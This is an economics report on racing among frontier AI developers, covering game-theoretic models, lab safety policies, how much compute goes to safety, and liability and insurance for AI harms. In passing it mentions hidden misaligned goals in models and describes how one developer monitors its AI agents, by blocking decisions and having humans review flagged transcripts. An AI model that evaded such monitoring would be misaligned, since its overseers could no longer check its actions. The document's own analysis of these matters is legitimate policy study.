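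Competition can also make firms wait too long to release their products. If tests are unreliable and the products are very similar, a firm can best learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm would then like the other to release first, and sometimes neither does, although their combined earnings would be higher if both released at once.

### The prize and the shared danger

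AI developers in a race have two reasons to go too fast, because they want the prize for being first and they bear only part of the danger they create. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. The period studied runs from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three. Going more slowly gives safety research more time, so each month of delay reduces the danger.

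A developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan shows that this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, it would be 0.25%, because slowing down together would not change anyone's chance of winning.

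| | Computing for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or about 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if developers first had to count all the danger they create, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The prize and the ignored danger reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger is also more willing to chase the prize. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the reduction to the prize.

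The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how attractive the prize would have to be to produce such a race, not how dangerous the real race is. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize's average contribution would be 44%.

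### More rivals or more money

In the same model, two developers would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would devote as much as they could and face an 81% risk. With more rivals, each developer has more competitors to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger. This comparison assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

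Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different set-up and reach a similar conclusion about rivals. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources, such as staff and chips, between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed.

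The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, and giving firms more resources makes AGI both arrive sooner and safer. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous, and firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

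A limit on computer chips can therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms. For example, a developer with 100 units of computing power might use 70 for speed and 30 for safety. If a new limit leaves it with 80 units, it might keep 60 for speed to avoid falling too far behind, and cut safety to 20. AGI would then arrive later but be less safe. In a crowded market, the same limit would delay AGI and make it safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough support to pursue both speed and safety. Whether the real industry is above or below the critical number depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, so people who disagree about the danger may have good reason to disagree about chip limits too.

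### Can rivals slow down together?

In most of these models, firms choose only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

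Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 5% and there is no risk of disaster. If one firm slows down while the other races, it gives up 15 points of growth compared with racing. The following outcomes assume a constant risk of disaster whenever the firms are ahead of safety research.

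| Risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5–15% a year | Both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects |
| Above 15% a year | Holding back is stable, and constant racing is not |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Faster safety research helps by lowering the two thresholds. They would fall to 1% and 3% if it moved at 90% of the firms' maximum speed, because the firms would then lose very little growth by keeping pace with it.

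For cooperation to work, the leader has to slow down or pause until the follower catches up, and then the two continue together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. The model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society.

Cooperation also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. A firm that can work in secret before it releases a model can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a 15% discount rate and a 6% annual risk of disaster, the agreement fails if firms can hide their progress for more than about a year. At a 10% risk, that limit rises to almost six years. Frontier developers keep their strongest models private for a time, so outside evaluators like the METR staff at Anthropic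 could help rivals trust each other if the evaluators can report what they see.

Greater danger helps firms cooperate in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the slower firm still earns money and so has something to protect. It has the opposite effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner takes nearly everything and waiting has almost no value. In that model, raising the risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors rush ahead even though they expect to lose by it. A warning about catastrophe will therefore restrain competitors more if they think second place is worth having.

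Economists also disagree about what happens when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the developer's promise to slow down is convincing. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three developers leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Even when rivals slow down, they only partly match the first developer, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

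### Why the models disagree

The table compares the assumptions that matter most.

| Model | Who chooses what | Who loses from an accident | What being first brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | A developer and its clients choose safety training | The clients | Nothing |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams trade safety for speed | Everyone | Most of the prize, if enmity is high |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources between speed and safety | Everyone | AGI before the others |
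| Choi and colleagues | Two firms choose when to release | The firm for part of the harm, society for the rest | A larger market share |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms choose how fast to develop | Both firms | Higher profits while ahead |
| Gan | Developers choose how much computing goes to research | All developers | Better odds of a prize |

In Tsoy's model, agencies bear the damage from their own accidents, so they try to prevent accidents, and competition makes them try harder. In the racing models, a careless firm damages everyone, and customers have almost no influence. Developers in Gan's model serve customers with leftover computing power, but the revenue doesn't affect the developers' choices. That assumption may be reasonable if the prize for winning is enormous, but it excludes any pressure from buyers who want safer products.

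The same developer can face both kinds of competition, because clients will pay to prevent leaks but hardly at all for safeguards against weapons. The balance depends on who its customers are. CNAS (2026), a report from a US think tank, divides the uses of AI into business, consumer and government markets and a developer's own internal work, and finds that demand for safety differs among them. When a developer earns money by using its best models internally, it has no clients who could complain about those models.

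The size of the prize for being first is harder to settle. If customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later, being first isn't worth much, and the industry more closely resembles the one Tsoy describes. If AI speeds up research on the next model, an early lead could keep growing. Gan estimates that making the prize half as sensitive to speed would lower the risk from 75% to 49%. Easy switching between suppliers might therefore improve safety, even though customers switch only to get a better model.

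Tsoy also assumes that agencies know how much safety training a model has had. If they didn't, the access fee couldn't reward the developer for doing more, and a developer interested only in profit would do none beyond the minimum. The agencies would have to do the rest themselves, and nobody would do the extra training for problems that only the developer can fix, such as a hidden tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

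Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower investment in safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind will cut safety to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need the same knowledge to cooperate. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, while the teams in the older model choose only once. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to improve safety among developers that have already agreed to hold back than among those still racing.

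### What developers have done

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay did not stop the race and may have lost Anthropic the lead with consumers, much as Gan's model would predict for a developer that holds back alone.

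Safety policies have since made room for competition. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, and most of this work is voluntary. Some of the plans have an exception for rivals:

- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk.
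- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 warned that its own precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

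In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This rule would not require a company in second place to delay, and a company in a close race could easily persuade itself that it wasn't leading.

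These policies are good evidence that managers think about rivals when deciding how careful to be, but weaker evidence that competition has already made models less safe. OpenAI's clause describes something it may do, and a company that wants to drop an expensive promise for other reasons can cite its competitors as the reason. The time spent on testing is a more direct measure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, while one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both accounts could be true, so the shorter time alone doesn't show that the tests got worse.

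Developers also sometimes copy each other's precautions. OpenAI let in outside evaluators a month after Anthropic did, though the incidents with its own agents had given it other reasons to. Developers can copy this kind of precaution without falling behind in capability, so it is much easier to copy than a pause.

### Calls for a limit on everyone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

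The racing models explain why a company might ask for such limits while it continues to race. Each developer could prefer that everyone go slowly and still lose by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm could have this motive whether or not it is also concerned for the public.

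Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from new competitors. The details of a rule can help to test that suspicion. Anthropic or OpenAI could afford an expensive licence more easily than a start-up could. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give their rivals a chance to catch up, so a leader that supports one is giving up something valuable.

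Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much by going faster. If audits forced all three developers in the model to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would undo part of the benefit by racing harder, putting the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

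On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed the missing limit. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without improving its text prediction, so they could obey the limit and keep racing.

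## Does spending on security and AI safety grow with revenue?

Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as it had been a year earlier. Its safety spending probably rose too, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Safety's share can be measured against a company's compute (the processing time of its chips), staff, published papers or revenue, and the result depends on which is used because they grow at different speeds. If revenue doubles and research staff triple while the safety team grows by half, the company employs more safety researchers than before, but the team is smaller relative to both revenue and research staff.

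### Several shares from one company

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers publish how they use their compute. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary developer.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with almost no effect on capability | 4% |

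If the last row is all safety research, this developer uses 4% of its compute for safety. It could also report 5.9%, as a share of research compute alone, or 8% of all compute, by counting the filters as safety. If a quarter of its capability research also made models safer, it could include that and report that 29% of its research compute went to safety.

Dean and Larsen would not accept the 29% figure, because they count research as capability work if it improves capability at all, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They want a rule that could limit how fast AI improves, and a company under such a limit would relabel as much of its capability research as it could.

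The same rule works less well for measuring how much safety work a company does. All reinforcement learning from human feedback would count as capability research, for example, because it also made models more useful. A strict definition therefore gives a low estimate of safety work, while a loose one lets a developer count most of its ordinary product development as safety.

Someone also has to check the figures. Dean and Larsen want developers to log every job their chips run, publish the totals about every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An independent auditor would verify the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that the auditor must also make sure the company has not left out any compute. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about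 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capability research, but if the error is six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the imaginary developer's safety budget.

### What organisations budget for security

Records of cybersecurity spending go back further and come mostly from surveys. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search ask security chiefs about their budgets every year. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations in sectors that EU law treats as critical, such as energy, transport and health care. The consultancy Deloitte has surveyed financial companies.

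| Survey | Who answered | Security's share of the technology budget | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, 2025 | 587 security chiefs, mostly in North America | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| ENISA, spending in 2023 | 1,350 organisations in the EU | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Deloitte, 2020 | About 50 financial companies | 10.9% | 10.1% |

In the first row, security budgets grew by an average of 4% while their share of technology spending fell. If the averages describe a typical company, its whole technology budget grew by about 14%, presumably because it was buying more cloud services and AI. Security budgets had grown by 17% in 2022 and 8% in 2024, so their growth was also slowing.

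Small changes in these surveys don't mean much, because different people answer each year. The 2024 edition of the IANS survey put security's share for 2024 at 13.2%, but the 2025 edition put it at 11.9% for the same year. That difference is larger than the fall the 2025 edition reported. ENISA's increase is bigger, and the median organisation's security budget doubled from €0.7 million to €1.4 million. But many of these organisations were preparing for stricter EU security rules, so the increase doesn't show that their customers wanted more protection.

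Compared with revenue, security budgets are tiny. Deloitte's financial companies spent 0.48% of revenue on security in 2020, up from 0.34% the year before. The IANS respondents spent 0.69% in 2024, up from 0.50% in 2020, so in those years security spending grew faster than revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue would have spent about $7 million. (CrowdStrike's 29% of revenue for research is a different kind of figure, since security is what CrowdStrike sells.)

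A company that doubles in size may not need to double its security budget. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a loss four times as large justified less than three times the spending. The security rules that one team writes for 5,000 employees can also serve 10,000. It may therefore be sensible for a growing company to spend a smaller share of its revenue on security, and if the share rises, the reason may be that attacks have become worse.

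AI safety engineering similarly has some costs that are fixed and some that grow with use. Inventing a method for detecting deception in a model costs about the same whether the model has a million users or a hundred million, so spending on research grows only if someone decides to increase it. Filters that check every conversation cost more as customers send more messages, so spending on them rises automatically with sales.

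### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes three measurements, including how the company divides its compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as saying it chose compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

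Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, for two reasons:

- It leaves out work that improves both capability and safety, much as Dean and Larsen recommend.
- It leaves out the compute that runs safety filters, which Anthropic counts separately.

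The 6% is also a poor measure of how much effort Anthropic's staff put into safety, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a large model. Researchers can study a finished model for months with a small fraction of the chips that trained it.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is another example. IT之家 reports that an automated system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so most worrying ones. These reviews take almost no compute but could catch the most important failure.

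Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, but news reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that 12% of all research compute went to AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, safety has a larger share of the compute used by AI agents than of research compute as a whole. That would make sense, since agents can run many small experiments with little compute, while capability research needs huge training runs.

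### Compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was $16.3 billion, and compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, 2026). Compute cost $9.9 billion that quarter.

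Spending on compute has grown almost as sharply over a longer period. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI compares Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in that quarter with $433 million in all of 2023. He also estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

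To turn Anthropic's 6% into dollars, you need to know how much of its compute goes to research. If half does, research would have used about $5 billion of compute in the third quarter. Safety research would have used 6% of that, or $0.3 billion, which is under 2% of the quarter's revenue.

Half is an assumption, and the real share may be higher. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, which would make training about 60% of the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work as well as research, so I treat it as a high estimate.

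| Research's share of compute | Safety research, third quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.30 billion | 1.7% |
| 60% | $0.36 billion | 2.1% |
| 73% | $0.43 billion | 2.6% |

All three rows assume that the July figure held for the whole quarter and that an hour of safety research cost as much as any other hour of compute. The second assumption is doubtful. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the quarter's compute came from short-term deals that were much more expensive than Anthropic's long contracts. None of the rows includes salaries, which are probably a larger share of the cost of safety research than of training.

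One week's figure from July 2026 can't show a trend, because safety's share of research could have either risen or fallen to reach it. Suppose Anthropic also put half of its compute into research in 2023, and a fifth of that research was on safety. Safety would have received $43 million that year, and by late 2026 its annual rate of spending would have risen about 27-fold while its share of research fell from 20% to 6%. If the share had instead been 2% in 2023, spending would have risen about 270-fold and the share would have tripled.

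Keeping spending at a constant share of revenue would also have been difficult. A safety team of 50 would have had to grow to 700 in a year to match the growth in Anthropic's sales. Few people have the right experience, and every other developer wants to hire them too. More compute per researcher could make up for some of the shortage, especially if AI agents run the experiments.

Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, while many of its customers have no long-term contract. If sales fell, a company in that position would look for savings in spending it hadn't already committed to, including salaries and grants for safety research. But it might also have idle chips, which its safety team could use at very little extra cost.

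### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve a share of its resources for AI safety. In July 2023, it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike would lead the work in a new team called Superalignment.

Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, or whether the compute would be spread evenly over the four years.

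In August 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This promise is much easier to keep than the original because it could include misuse filters and the training that makes ChatGPT follow instructions, while the original was for research on a single problem. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much it has devoted to safety under either version, and the original promise's four years end in July 2027.

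Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the promise would have become less important over time, because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since then, in line with You's estimate for its spending, it had 27 times as much by July 2026. A fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the 2026 total. A growing company can keep a promise of a fixed amount more easily than a promise of a fixed share, and outsiders can easily mistake one for the other.

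### Staff, papers and grants

Staff numbers would help show whether safety spending is growing, since people are the main cost of much safety research, but the available numbers are old or unofficial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, so the group's share of the staff fell even further. These counts leave out people working on everyday misuse.

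Google DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI reported that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, grew much more slowly, by 9% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. But most of that revenue comes from advertising, and a comparison with Google's spending on AI would probably be less favourable.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Meta used to say that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, but most of them dealt with content and accounts on its social networks. Comparing the two numbers directly would therefore exaggerate the difference in how much the companies cared about AI safety.

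Published papers are easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety makes up a falling share of what Anthropic publishes, and argues that the company's reputation for safety dates mostly from around 2023. It also suggests that the share may be falling because the people who build products such as Claude Code have started to publish more, in which case Anthropic could be doing as much safety research as before, or more. Comparing companies is harder still, because Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their websites.

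Papers from the whole AI field show the difference between growth and share more clearly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that the number of articles on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but still made up about 2% of AI research. The consultancy Concordia AI found that Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models more than doubled in the year to mid-2025, though universities and state-backed laboratories wrote many of them.

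Developers also fund outside researchers. OpenAI set up a $10 million grant programme in 2023 and gave $7.5 million in 2026 to a research fund led by the British government. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends $7.5 million on compute in about 80 minutes. Grants can still matter a lot to recipients, because a university group can work for a year on less than a developer spends on one training run.

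No other large developer appears to have published a figure like Anthropic's 6%, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, release enough financial information for Epoch AI to separate their research compute from their other compute and their staff costs, but the breakdown has no category for safety. Customers and investors can't tell whether a company that publishes no figure spends more on safety than Anthropic or almost nothing.

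### Who should give up the compute?

Many researchers think safety's share should be far higher than 6%. Gan cites a 2024 proposal that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A developer has a limited number of chips at any given moment, so a larger share for safety leaves fewer for customers or for capability research. Gan uses a model to examine which of the two should get fewer.

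The model covers one developer over the same 18 months as Gan's racing model. The developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator chooses the split of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking 22% of their compute reduces the value of the service by only 11.5%, because each extra unit of compute is worth less to them than the one before. Safety's share of compute can then rise from 5% to almost 15%. Safety knowledge grows only about 36% faster as a result, because under the model's assumptions half of it comes from work that needs no special compute, such as studying AI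 models already in use, and the rest has diminishing returns.

If the compute comes from capability research, AI improves more slowly, and safety researchers have more time to prepare for each new level. The delay also exposes the world for longer to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main example, the extra preparation time outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from customers would reduce the danger more.

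But customers lose something in both cases, because slower research also makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when the period ends. How much of that compute they could use determines which source leaves them with the smaller loss. The table shows the reduction in danger for each unit of service that customers lose.

| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Taking it from customers | Taking it from capability research |
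|---|---|---|
| 95%, because they can use everything research releases | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45%, because they can use no more than before | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers would get 63.5%. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports both rows. Gan quotes its description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that chips could move easily from research to customers. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic might be left with equipment poorly suited to its needs.

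The result also depends on the share of compute that research uses at the start. Above about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it released. Gan argues that Anthropic is past this point, because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. I am less sure, because some of that 73% serves free users, and Gan also gives a less extreme estimate in which the figure could be as low as 62%, which is below the threshold.

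A company choosing where to take compute from would consider its own revenue, whichever source is better for society. If no more than 38% of Anthropic's compute spending served paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, each dollar spent serving them brought in at least $4.50 in revenue on average. Anthropic says that demand has usually exceeded its capacity, so taking compute from customers would probably mean lost sales. Taking it from capability research wouldn't reduce revenue immediately but could let a rival get ahead. Gan's model leaves out prices and the developer's own goals, so it can't predict which loss a company would choose, or whether the company would accept either without a regulator. Customers who wouldn't give up much privacy to help catch misuse probably wouldn't accept slower answers voluntarily either.

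Gan also finds that safety research should come early. A discovery in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, while customers get more from each chip later, when models are better. Giving safety research a lot of compute at first, all of it taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute then falls by at least 10% a month while the regulator can adjust both.

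So a safety share that falls as revenue grows could be part of a good plan, provided it started high. Economic growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner can instead favor a rising share, because people who are already rich gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan's model favors a falling share because it gives a unit of service the same weight whenever customers receive it and assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. Safety learning in the model also depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so growth in total compute doesn't help it. If safety research benefits from more chips in the same way as everything else, there is less reason to let the share fall.

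## Can law and insurance make AI developers pay for safety?

Customers pay little for safeguards that mostly protect strangers. The law could make up for that missing demand by making developers pay for the harm they cause, but a developer can't pay more than it owns.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society has reason to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk. But the developer's owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so they have reason to spend only up to $100 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. Higher damages don't close the gap, because the owners would still spend at most $100 million even if the accident did $100 trillion of harm.

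Smaller companies have even less reason to be careful. The last column of the table shows the case where the law also makes each developer buy $20 billion of insurance and the insurer charges less for lower risk.

| Developer's worth | Most it would spend to remove the risk | The same, with compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $102 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $12 million |
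| $1 billion | $0.1 million | $2.1 million |

The $20 billion figure is the most insurance any company can buy commercially, as estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so even the whole industry couldn't cover the $10 trillion accident. Compulsory insurance would make the start-up in the table willing to pay 21 times as much for safety, but would hardly affect the largest developer.

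Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt most AI start-ups, except possibly Anthropic. Anthropic now takes in that much in about three and a half months, though most of it goes on costs. Trout also doubts that developers' inability to pay full damages is the industry's main problem, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. They probably wouldn't, but insurers could cover losses of that size. We can infer much less from this example about an accident that costs ten times what the company is worth.

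Victims could also receive far less than the owners lose, because much of an AI developer's value lies in its staff and reputation, and it can lose both in a bankruptcy.

### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI developers pay some of the damages for a possible catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would order the developer to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss.

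In the example, the developer ignores $900 million of expected harm. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, and the same precautions would prevent both it and the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $90 billion for the near miss would then add the missing $900 million to the developer's expected liability, and the developer could afford them. If the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 2,000, the court would have to award $1.8 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. So the proposal works only when several near misses are likely to come before a catastrophe.

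American law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss would rarely be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, that ratio would limit punitive damages to about $90 million, a thousandth of the amount required in the example. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most of the people endangered by a near miss would not be part of it.

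A developer facing a $90 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, or to prevent only the accidents that a court would notice. A jury would need evidence of how close the accident came to a catastrophe, and the developer would hold much of that evidence.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout's argument for compulsory insurance depends more on the insurer's ability to inspect developers, set conditions and pay for research than on the size of the policy. Trout expects this to help little with ordinary product failures, since competition already pushes developers to fix faults that annoy customers. Trout therefore proposes requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes.

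A single specialised insurer would cover all the developers, ideally as a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If one developer's safety research made the others safer too, a shared insurer would save money on every policy, so it would have a reason to fund work that no developer would fund alone. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would then only be moving its own money around.

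Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. The idea has other weaknesses. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, being insured makes developers less careful. A mutual might be lenient with the companies that own it. Lawmakers might also treat insurance as a reason not to regulate.

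Benjamin Gil Friedman, another legal scholar, proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. If there were four developers worth $1 trillion each, victims could collect up to $4 trillion. The developer that caused the accident would still lose only its own $1 trillion, but each of its rivals would face $100 million in expected losses and so have a good reason to watch it. The rivals would also have to pay for a mistake they might have been unable to prevent.

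Trout has also suggested that the government could cover what insurers won't and charge for it. In the example, the developer would pay $900 million, in effect a tax on risk. The rate would be hard to set, however. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the payment should be $9 billion.

### The chatbot lawsuits

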